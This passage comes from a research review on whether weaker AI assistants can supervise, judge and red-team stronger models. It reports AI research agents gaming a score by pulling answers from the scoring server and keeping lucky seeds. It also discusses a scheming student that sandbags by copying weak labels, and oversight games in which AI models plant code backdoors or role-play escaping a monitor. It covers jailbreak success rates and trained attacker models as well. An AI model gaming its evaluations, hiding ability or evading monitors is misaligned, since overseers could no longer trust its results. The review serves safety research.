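Under stronger assumptions, Yao and colleagues also prove that the student improves on the supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. One assumption is that the student can represent the correct answer. Another holds when training adjusts only the model's last layer. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) later removed this second assumption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*.

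*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that disagreement between a student and its supervisor does not always mean improvement, so a lab cannot in general measure progress without correct answers. The paper gives an example, for a simple kind of student, in which two different sets of correct answers are consistent with the same supervisor labels and student predictions. Training on the labels lowers the squared error by 3 under one set and raises it by 1 under the other. Without correct answers, no method can tell which case applies. A lab using a restricted assistant as a supervisor therefore needs some correct answers from elsewhere, if only to check that the training is helping. How many it needs to choose among several supervisors depends on the number of supervisors and how they differ, not on the size of the student.

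Li and Cai also qualify the advice to pick the most accurate supervisor, because the result depends on which of the supervisor's errors the student learns. In another of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different situations. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the supervisors' largest errors are of a kind the student can represent. An assistant with many errors that the subject will not learn could be a better teacher than one with a few errors that it will learn.

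This could be a problem for an assistant that lacks particular dangerous skills. Its mistakes would probably cluster in the fields its developers removed, and a stronger model may learn a regular pattern of mistakes more easily than scattered ones. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes a related failure, in which the strong model becomes confidently wrong on examples in the weak model's blind spots. Across four training pipelines, the variance of the strong model's predictions showed some promise as an early warning.

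### AI agents as the researchers

In all of this work, humans chose the training method and the weak model only supplied labels. In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues let AI agents choose the method. They asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of raising PGR. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chat replies, much like the reward modeling task where Burns and colleagues got their worst results.

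Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment and started from a different, deliberately vague idea. The agents shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. They never saw the correct answers, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR score.

Two of the human authors had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Agents without separate starting ideas soon settled on similar approaches, but they still got almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A fixed research workflow made the agents worse because it pushed them into full experiments before they had tested the idea on a small scale.

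The comparison favors the agents somewhat. The humans were tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also keep whatever happened to score well on the test questions, and Wen and colleagues admit that this made the test set more like practice material. The 0.97 therefore probably overestimates how well the method would do on new questions of the same kind.

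Transfer to other tasks is a better check. The researchers applied the two most successful methods to judging math and code, changing only the settings. Anthropic reports a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code for the best method, and the code score was still twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

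Several of the successful methods got most of their information from the student. One that reached a PGR of 0.93 searched the student's internal activity for a signal that reversed when the two replies swapped places, as a judgment of which reply is better should. The search used no labels, but the weak teacher's labels helped determine which end of the signal meant "better" and how much to trust each example. If methods like this work widely, a supervisor can be quite weak, as long as the student's internal activity already contains the answer and the researcher can find it.

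### Gaming the score, and a test on a production model

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On math, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and had the student choose it without using the teacher at all.
- On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also worked out which model had written each program and which models tended to be right.
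- Some agents repeated the same training with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server. They submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the higher score showed which answer was right.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict, such as ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that used them. A weaker assistant might be worse at finding such loopholes, which would be an advantage, but the study did not test one.

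Wen and colleagues then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to Anthropic's summary, this was the agents' most effective method, but the full report describes one that had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. It is therefore unclear whether anyone has tried the best method on a production model.

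The method asks the untrained student the same question in several ways and uses its preferences to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong. According to the full report, it failed on Anthropic's data because those preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers had only asked the model to answer "A" or "B", and they suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better. One failed attempt is not much evidence against the approach, but it does show that 0.97 on two small open models is weak evidence of what the same research would achieve on a frontier model. A later part of this report covers how well methods transfer from small models to large ones.

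The study's main limitation as evidence about restricted assistants is that the agents doing the research were far more capable than the models they studied. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model, while the student had only four billion parameters and the teacher was weaker still. The result shows that a strong AI can find a good method for weak supervision, but not that a weak one would have found it.

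### Students that hold back

The students in these experiments had no apparent reason to underperform, but a scheming subject might. It could learn to reproduce the weak labels, including their mistakes, and withhold its better answers. The lab couldn't identify scheming from the resulting low PGR alone, because an honest student on a hard task also gets a low PGR, as the reward-modeling results show.

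Training on correct answers might bring out the hidden ability, but a lab needs weak supervision because correct answers are scarce. Some of the methods that raised PGR could also strengthen the student's deception. For example, rewarding a student for its own confident answers helps only if those answers are honest. The method that Wen and colleagues tried on Sonnet 4 has the same weakness, because it uses the student's stated preferences to correct the teacher. Answers read from the student's internal activity may be harder to fake, but the experiments described here did not test this on a student trying to hide something.

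### Whether labeling resembles research

A labeler and a researcher can both be weaker than the model they work on, but they need different abilities. The labeler answers questions someone else has written, while the researcher decides which questions to ask, which method to use and when the evidence is good enough. In the weak-to-strong experiments, humans or Claude Opus 4.6 made those decisions, not the weak model.

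Mistakes also have different effects. A student can ignore many of its supervisor's wrong labels because it knows more about the task. An assistant's research report is usually read by a human, who may not know enough to notice a mistake. The lab could ask the stronger model to correct the report, but then it would be relying on the model whose safety is in question.

PGR also makes the research unusually easy to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks with no clear measure of success, on which human judgment is systematically wrong. These include deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a real one, and combining many results into a single estimate of risk. If ten papers each suggest that a model is safe but all depend on the same mistaken assumption, together they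 are much weaker evidence than they seem. Raising a PGR score does not show that an assistant can notice such a shared mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss a plan in which each generation of AI studies the next. The hope is that if each step is small, the weaker model will be able to do the research needed for the stronger one. The plan applies bootstrapping to research rather than to labels. They think it could fail even if no model is scheming, because errors that reviewers cannot spot would end up in the safety assessment.

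Anthropic suggests that if better methods of weak supervision carried over to many tasks, a lab could use them to train a model to do research that is hard to score, such as planning a project. The weak model's labels would then help produce a capable researcher, but the lab would again have to decide whether to trust it, because it would no longer be weak.

At least one study has directly tested a weaker model as the researcher. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet was only slightly weaker than Opus, scoring 156 against 158 on a general index of ability, and it received audit feedback on each attempt.

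## Judging the outputs of a stronger model

A weak assistant may be able to judge a stronger model's work if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. But a stronger model with something to hide would choose its outputs to mislead the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how a judge's chances against such an opponent depend on the capability gap between them.

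### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between a *Guard*, usually the weaker model, and a *Houdini*, which tries to get something past the Guard. They rate the players with the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

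$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give a probability of one half. If the Guard is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and the probability is 1/11, or about 9 percent. At 800 points behind, it is about 1 percent.

These ratings measure skill at one game, and each model has one rating as Guard and another as Houdini. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' replies. They propose that game skill depends on general ability in three stages. Below a certain level, a model can't play meaningfully, so small gains in general ability make no difference. Above that level, skill rises linearly with general ability until the model plays as well as the game allows.

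One test of this used a counting game in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can force a win. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the three stages, leveling off once the models had found the winning strategy.

A general gap of 400 points does not always give the Guard a 9 percent chance of winning. If game skill rises by half a point for every point of general ability, the gap in the game is 200 points and the Guard wins 24 percent of the time. If both players are on the upper plateau, the general gap has no effect. A game can also favor one side even when the two models are equally capable.

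### Four games and very different odds

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games that stand in for real oversight. One was Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify one secret killer through discussion and voting. More capable models were better in both roles, but the villagers gained more from extra ability than the killer did.

In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the Guard picks the winner. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. This would make sense if each debater's extra skill cancels out the other's. Two other question sets gave similar results. On a fourth, general ability made little difference for judges or debaters.

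In Backdoor Code, the Houdini adds a hidden flaw to a Python program. The program must still pass its original tests but give a wrong output on an input the Houdini chose, and the Guard must fail to flag it. General ability helped the Houdinis more than the Guards because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors escaped notice no more often than those from weaker models. This is encouraging for code review by a weaker model, although the backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to humans.

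The last game, Wargames, is a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company and a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the story and decides after five rounds whether the AI got out. Greater capability helped the monitor but hardly helped the escaping AI. The result depends on what the narrator judges plausible, and the narrator often reused details, such as naming the scientist whom the AI tries to manipulate Dr. Anya Sharma in 12 percent of the transcripts.

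For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. A judge who flips a coin is right half the time in Debate, whereas a player who acts at random almost never wins the other three games. The Mafia figure may therefore reflect more skill than the Debate figure, even though it is much lower.

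Engels and colleagues calculated all four figures from straight lines fitted to the ratings, assuming that the lines never level off, rather than measuring win rates directly. In the Backdoor Code games that the models played, even the strongest Houdinis did not do significantly better than 50 percent against the weakest Guards. The 10 percent estimate probably depends on extending the lines to attackers stronger than any in the experiment. The Houdinis were also ordinary models instructed to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might do better.

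The differences between the games still matter for a restricted assistant because a lab can choose how its assistant oversees the subject. Engels and colleagues recommend arrangements in which the Guard starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the Houdini does.

### Chains of overseers

The estimates also assume that the lab may use a chain of overseers, in which each model that passes becomes the trusted overseer of a somewhat stronger one. This is called *nested scalable oversight*, and it applies bootstrapping to judging. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

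Whether a chain of overseers helps depends on which side the game favors. Suppose game skill rises point for point with general ability, and the final subject is 400 points above the first overseer. In an even game, a single step succeeds 9 percent of the time. Each of two 200-point steps succeeds 24 percent of the time, so both succeed only 6 percent of the time. Now suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage against a Houdini of equal general ability. A single step succeeds 50 percent of the time, a full two-step chain 58 percent, and a full four-step chain 52 percent. A few intermediate overseers help in a game that favors the Guard, but too many add chances to fail.

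This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a model is trustworthy once its overseer has won one game. Neither assumption is reliable. If the first overseer misses a flaw because of a blind spot that all the models share, the later overseers will probably miss it too. A monitor that catches a backdoor stops one attack but doesn't make the attacker trustworthy.

### Debates with weak judges

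Experiments on debate have mostly compared it with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer. The experimenter usually assigns that answer so that it is correct half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate as the consultants improved. It also found that judges of debates became more accurate as the debaters improved.

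This kind of consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the expert defends a wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary model does not do. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weak language models as judges on a wide range of tasks, also tried *open consultancy*, in which the expert chooses its own side. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that open consultancy was hard to beat reliably in both studies. If the expert is usually right and chooses its own side, a judge who simply believes it will usually be right too.

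Neither version is much like a scheming subject, which would probably answer nearly every question truthfully and lie on the few that affected its goals. A judge who deferred to such a model would have high average accuracy but miss every important lie. To be useful for safety, debate has to help when the stronger model is wrong, even if it adds little overall.

Recchia and colleagues tested for this with human judges. They asked 192 people difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, and told them the model was usually but not always correct. Everyone could question the model, but half first read its arguments for both answers. Reading both sides made no difference to overall accuracy, but improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong. In a second study, participants checked the model's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, including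 the wrong ones.

A judge can be good at spotting errors and still do no better than someone who always believes the model. If the model is right 75 percent of the time, a judge who catches half of its mistakes gains 12.5 percentage points of accuracy over someone who accepts every answer. If the same judge also rejects one in six of the correct answers, the gain disappears. As the model improves, there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to reject by accident.

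An earlier, more hopeful study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people working with a language model did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The successful participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works only if the judge can answer some questions that the model gets wrong. A restricted assistant will be able to answer few such questions, so its advantage would have to come from evidence, such as the results of running the stronger model's code or comparing the answers of two copies of it.

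The judges in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* were language models, which makes that study closer to the case of a restricted assistant. Better models were better judges on three of the four question sets. These judges had apparently not reached the level at which, according to the debate theorem, a judge's ability stops mattering, so weakening a judge would probably make it less accurate.

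### How many human labels a judge can replace

A lab often wants to know how frequently the subject gives wrong or unsafe answers, rather than whether one particular answer is wrong. Human labels are expensive, so the lab might have people label a few hundred answers and use an assistant to score thousands more. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many human labels this can save.

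Dorner and colleagues first show that the raw scores of a fairly accurate judge can be badly misleading. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Scored against the judge's answers, a model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Model A therefore scores 95 and Model B scores 85, although B is better. Real results are less extreme, but the ranking changed a great deal when they scored the ten best models on a popular multiple-choice test against the answers of Llama 3 70B.

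The standard way to correct a judge's bias is to measure it on the answers that people have labeled, and subtract it. If the judge approves 85 percent of 10,000 answers, but its approval rate is 5 percentage points too high on the human-labeled sample, the corrected estimate is 80 percent. This removes the bias, but the correction has a margin of error because it comes from a small sample, and collecting more verdicts from the judge does not shrink that margin.

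How much the judge helps depends on $\rho$, the correlation between its verdicts and the true scores. Even an unlimited number of verdicts is worth no more than multiplying the number of human labels by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the subject's answers are, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the multiplier is at most 2. A lab that would need 1,000 human labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with such a judge.

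The judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are mistakes to find, which limits how many human labels its verdicts can save. Suppose the subject gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. If the judge catches 50 of the subject's mistakes, misses the other 50 and rejects 50 correct answers, half of its rejections are wrong, and its verdicts save only about a fifth of the human labels. If it catches all 100 mistakes and its own 100 errors are all rejections of correct answers, it still saves only 44 percent.

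This example also shows why high agreement with humans means little. A judge that approved everything would agree with the human labels on 900 of the 1,000 answers but provide no information about the subject.

In experiments, the saving was often well below the theoretical limit. When the judge had to answer yes or no, the multiplier exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The multiplier was higher when the judge could give a probability, and slightly exceeded 2 for a subject 5 percent less accurate than the judge. It stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

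The limit depends on how accurately the judge rates answers, not on its general ability. Where checking is easy enough, a weaker model may make fewer mistakes as a judge than the subject makes in answering. If it makes half as many, the limit rises from 2 to 4. But being more accurate than the subject can be very hard for safety ratings. If a subject gives an unsafe reply once in a thousand times, a judge has to be right more than 99.9 percent of the time to raise the limit above 2, and many strong models would also fall short of that.

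A weak judge may be more useful for finding bad replies than for estimating how common they are. The theorem assumes that people label a random sample, but people looking for bad replies can read just the replies the judge flags. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies are unsafe, and a judge flags 200, including 9 of the unsafe ones. People can then find those 9 by reading 200 replies instead of 10,000, even though the other 191 flags were wrong. A restricted assistant that raises many false alarms could therefore still save a lot of work.

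### Judges that resemble the models they score

A judge's mistakes do more harm if they match those of the model it judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models' mistakes are. The measure it proposes, CAPA, counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce, and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Simple agreement is a poor measure because accurate models often agree even if their errors are unrelated. For example, two models with unrelated errors that are each right 90 percent of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions.

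In one study, nine models judged the answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41 percent right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51 percent.

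Judges tend to give similar models higher scores, partly because accurate models resemble one another and also deserve higher scores. But after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the preference for similar models remained in all nine judges. Similarity had a larger effect on the scores given by the smaller judges, which is a bad sign for restricted assistants.

Choosing a judge from another company does not fully solve the problem. Goel and colleagues compared more than 100 open-weight models and found that the more capable models were, the more their mistakes resembled those of comparable models from other developers. An older or weaker judge might avoid some of this overlap. But if a lab makes the restricted assistant by deleting a few fields of knowledge from the subject model, as GRAM allows, the assistant would probably share most of the subject's blind spots.

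Different mistakes are also useful in training. In 180 runs of weak-to-strong training, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where their predictions differed more from the supervisor's. These gains are only partly evidence about weak supervisors, because the supervisors, though smaller, were on average 4.1 points more accurate than the students were before training. The students then gained 7.4 points and overtook them.

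A lab choosing between two equally accurate judges should therefore prefer the one whose errors are less like those of the model being judged, and might accept a slightly less accurate judge for the same reason. These experiments did not measure how much accuracy is worth giving up.

### Choosing between research proposals

The judges discussed so far scored answers that are right or wrong. A research assistant also has to judge which experiments are worth doing, and there is no answer key for that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

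Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. At first, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after discussion. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate other researchers would agree 77 percent of the time.

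The AI models scored between about 41 and 60 percent. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, and the scores of the other 18 models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5's 60 percent is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 models had guessed on the 92 pairs, the best score might well have been about as high. Fable 5 also improved from 48 to 60 percent when it reasoned for longer, and showed a similar gain when it scored proposals one at a time, which is more persuasive evidence.

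Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Their stated probabilities shifted by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the researchers' rubric in their instructions advised against this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points when both proposals answered the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

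Most of the judges in TASTE were newer than the model that wrote the proposals, so the paper does not test a weak judge on a stronger model's work. It is evidence that a model with strong general capabilities can still be poor at predicting experts' research preferences. But those preferences are not the same as research quality. The experts had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and nobody ran the experiments to see which were useful.

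Research in other fields also suggests that choosing a direction is a separate skill. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies than the scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Here, though, the models matched the broad directions but fell far behind in their choice of concrete methods.

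General capability seems to help much more when a model can run experiments and learn from the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert to reach the same score. By this measure, frontier models' advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

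A lab that used a year-old model as its restricted assistant would therefore lose a lot of skill at running experiments toward a measurable goal. It might lose much less skill at choosing between safety proposals, because the newest models were also hardly better than chance on TASTE. In both cases, people would still have to choose the problems, at least until some model does better at it.

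## Red-teaming a model more capable than the attacker

A weak assistant seems suited to red-teaming because one successful attack is enough to expose a flaw, and the assistant is cheap enough to run on thousands of attempts. But if it finds nothing, the lab learns little.

Researchers have measured the effect of the capability gap more directly for red-teaming than for any other kind of alignment work. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) reports results for over 600 pairs of attacker and target models, with 29 targets in all. Each attacker tried to *jailbreak* its target, which means getting it to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The attackers were general-purpose models that worked much as human red-teamers do. Each got 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any attempt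 worked. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

### How success falls as the gap widens

Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law. Raw scores are a poor way to compare models near the top of the scale. A model that goes from 90 to 95 percent has halved its mistakes, while one that goes from 50 to 55 percent has removed only a tenth of them. The *logit* corrects for this by using the logarithm of the odds:

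$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 0.50 has a logit of 0, and 0.55 has a logit of 0.2. The step from 0.90 to 0.95 is almost four times as large, from 2.2 to 2.9. The capability gap is then the difference between the two models' logits:

$$\text{gap} = \text{logit}(\text{attacker's score}) - \text{logit}(\text{subject's score})$$

They then fitted a line for the attacker's success rate, also as a logit. The median line is

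$$\text{logit}(\text{success rate}) = 1.73 \times \text{gap} - 0.79$$

When attacker and subject are equally capable, the gap is zero and the success rate is about 31 percent. Each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by 5.6.

Suppose a lab's restricted assistant scores 0.62 and the subject scores 0.85. Their logits are 0.49 and 1.73 (the 1.73 matches the line's slope by coincidence), so the gap is −1.24. At that gap, the line gives a success rate of 5 percent for the assistant's attacks. If the two models swapped roles, the rate would be 79 percent.

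At a 5 percent success rate, the assistant would get the subject to comply with two or three of the 50 requests. Those would be real weaknesses that the lab could fix. The assistant would be much less useful for showing that a subject is safe, because it would miss most of the requests on which a stronger attacker would succeed.

The estimate would also be imprecise. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites a warning that small evaluations of language models give wide uncertainty intervals and unreliable comparisons. If the attacker succeeded in three of 50 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent. If it never succeeded, the rate could still be about 6 percent, and a different attacker could have a different rate.

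### The forecast for human red-teamers

Panfilov and colleagues used the same approach to forecast how well people will do against future models, giving humans an ability score of 0.898. In their median forecast, a human would succeed on 31 percent of requests against a model with the same score, 11 percent against one that scores 0.95, and 2 percent against one that scores 0.98. They conclude that attackers whose ability stays fixed, such as humans, may become ineffective as models improve. A restricted assistant would have the same problem, because its developers limit its ability while the models it tests get better.

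A 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues, cited in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that larger models were harder for people to break, but it compared only three model sizes. An exam score is also a crude measure of a human attacker's ability. Professional red-teamers share techniques, learn from months of failures and use other AI models, and none of this affects how many law or physics questions they can answer. The forecast is more convincing for a language model working alone, since it was fitted to data from such models.

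### How far to trust the numbers

The trend's direction seems solid, but the percentages are less certain. The paper's appendix gives a separate line for each subject, and these lines do not fit well with the median line. Leaving out some outliers, 19 of 23 subjects have a positive intercept, which means that an equally capable attacker would succeed more than half the time. The median of these intercepts therefore can't be −0.79, as the median line has it, so that line must come from some other calculation or contain a mistake.

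The difference matters a lot for a restricted assistant. The line for OpenAI's o3 has a slope of 1.01 and an intercept of 0.73. On that line, an equally capable attacker succeeds 67 percent of the time, and one with the capability gap in the example above succeeds 37 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. If the median intercept were +0.79, these success rates would be 69 and about 20 percent. A lab would do better to measure how much a weaker attacker lowers the success rate on its own models than to rely on the published line.

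The lines also fit the strongest subjects poorly. For these subjects, which are the most like those a restricted assistant would study, the capability gap explains only about 30 to 50 percent of the variation in attackers' success. The first version of the paper was titled *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), but the revised version calls the laws "trends", which seems closer to the evidence.

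Some of Meta's early Llama models did not follow the trend. They were much harder to jailbreak than expected from their modest test scores, probably because of how Meta trained them to refuse. Resistance to attack is therefore at least partly separate from capability, so a weak assistant might easily break a frontier model that had careless safety training.

Attackers of this kind use a judge model to score their attempts as they go. The judge's strength made little difference as long as the researchers checked all 25 attempts for each request at the end. This helps a lab whose judge is weak, but the lab still needs a reliable way to check the outputs, up to 1,250 of them for 50 requests. The judge's mistakes would matter more if the lab read only the attempts that a weak judge had picked out.

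### Which skills the attacker needs

Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than with their scores on the STEM parts. Panfilov and colleagues see this as a reason for developers to measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. Their concern was misuse, but the finding is also relevant to how to restrict an assistant.

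If the correlation reflects what attackers actually use, a lab could remove an assistant's knowledge of virology or chemistry without making it much worse at red-teaming, but removing its understanding of people would do much more damage. This is a problem because manipulation is one of the skills a lab would most want a possibly scheming assistant to lack. An assistant that can persuade a subject model to act against its training may also be able to persuade a researcher to trust a false result.

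This is a fairly loose inference from a correlation. The study did not remove a field of knowledge from an attacker and measure the effect. Models that do well in psychology usually do well in physics too, so the difference between the two correlations could come partly from which models were in the sample. All 50 requests also asked for harmful text, and an attacker trying to make a coding agent leak a password might depend more on technical knowledge.

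Someone also has to judge whether an attack succeeded. If the stronger model gives detailed instructions for making a dangerous chemical, an assistant that doesn't know chemistry can't tell whether they would work. It could still carry out the attacks if another model or a human expert graded the results, so a lab might want to restrict the attacker more than the grader.

### Small models trained to attack

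Panfilov and colleagues caution that attackers trained specifically for red-teaming may behave differently from the general-purpose models they used. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained such attackers, called *investigators*, in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. An investigator is a small model trained only to write a prompt that makes one particular subject model produce a given response.

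Training had three stages. First, the researchers collected ordinary prompts with the subject's replies and trained the investigator to work backward from a reply to the prompt. This is hard, but examples are easy to produce because the subject can generate as many replies as needed. Next, they gave the investigator harmful replies to aim for, had it propose several prompts for each, and reinforced the better prompts. Finally, they repeated the training while penalizing strategies the investigator had already found, so that it would look for new ones.

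The score in the second stage was the probability that the subject would give the desired reply. An attacker that sees only whether it succeeded learns nothing from a long run of refusals. A probability score also registers partial progress, such as a prompt that raises the chance of the reply from one in a million to one in a thousand, even though the subject would still almost always refuse. This requires access to the subject's output probabilities, which a developer has for its own models but an outside user often does not.

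The main investigator and its subject, Llama 3.1 8B, each had 8 billion parameters. Given 25 attempts at each request, the investigator succeeded on all 50 harmful requests in a standard set, up from 42 percent after the first stage of training. But it was built from Llama 3.1 8B, so the two models were roughly equal in capability.

In a test described in an appendix, an investigator with only 1 billion parameters, trained the same way, succeeded on 84 percent of the harmful requests against the same 8-billion-parameter subject. This was lower than the larger investigator's rate but still high. On the easier task of getting the subject to produce an exact harmful sentence, the smaller investigator succeeded 100 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the larger one.

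Li and colleagues counted successes with a GPT-4-based grader, which they say gives some false positives. They also found that training sometimes produced investigators that passed an AI judge's check without producing the behavior the judge was supposed to detect. The true success rates may therefore be somewhat lower than reported, though probably not by enough to change the conclusion about the small investigator.

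Investigators also tried to elicit behavior that was not harmful in the usual sense. Given a common misconception, such as that bulls charge at a matador's cape because red makes them angry, they got the subject to support it 85 percent of the time with 25 attempts. For odd behaviors taken from a psychiatric manual, the figure was 81 percent. The first stage of training alone had given 82 and 76 percent, so the later stages added little. The same 8-billion-parameter model served as subject and judge in these tests, so the judge may share any misconception the subject believes.

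### Using a trained attacker on a new subject

The researchers also tried prompts from the 8-billion-parameter investigator on other models, without training it against them. Most of these models were far more capable than the investigator. The table gives the share of the 50 harmful requests for which at least one of 25 prompts worked. The two columns differ in the chats used for the first stage of training.

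| Subject | Trained on real chats | Trained on synthetic chats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the training subject) | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, prompt in system message | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, prompt in user message | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 0% |

The result for Llama 3.3 70B is surprising because, on Panfilov and colleagues' median line, an attacker that far behind its target should mostly fail. But the two models come from the same developer and probably share much of their training, so they may share weaknesses. The attacker was much less successful against models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

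The second column suggests that much of that limited success came from what the investigator learned from humans. The real chats were conversations between people and chatbots, and some may have included jailbreak attempts. When Li and colleagues replaced them with chats written by an AI, the investigator had almost no success with GPT-4o or Claude. It still beat the model it had trained against, so it seems to have discovered what worked on that model by itself. Samples of 50 are small, but a drop from 13 successes to none against Claude is hard to attribute to chance.

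These percentages should not be placed on Panfilov and colleagues' curve. Both studies used 50 requests and 25 attempts, but the requests, subjects and graders were different. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that an attack success rate has a clear meaning only when the attacks it covers and the criteria for success are specified. Two rates are comparable only if those choices match. So the table does not show how many points of general ability training is worth. The safer conclusion is that a trained attacker can be very successful against a model it has practiced on, including one several times its size.

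The low rates against GPT-4o and Claude also come from a harder test than a lab would face, because the investigator was never trained against those models. A lab that owns the subject could train a new investigator against it, using the subject's output probabilities. Each of Li and colleagues' experiments ran on a single machine with eight graphics processors, so a lab could afford to do this for every new model. No experiment described here has tried it with a very small investigator and a current frontier model.

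### Behavior that almost never happens

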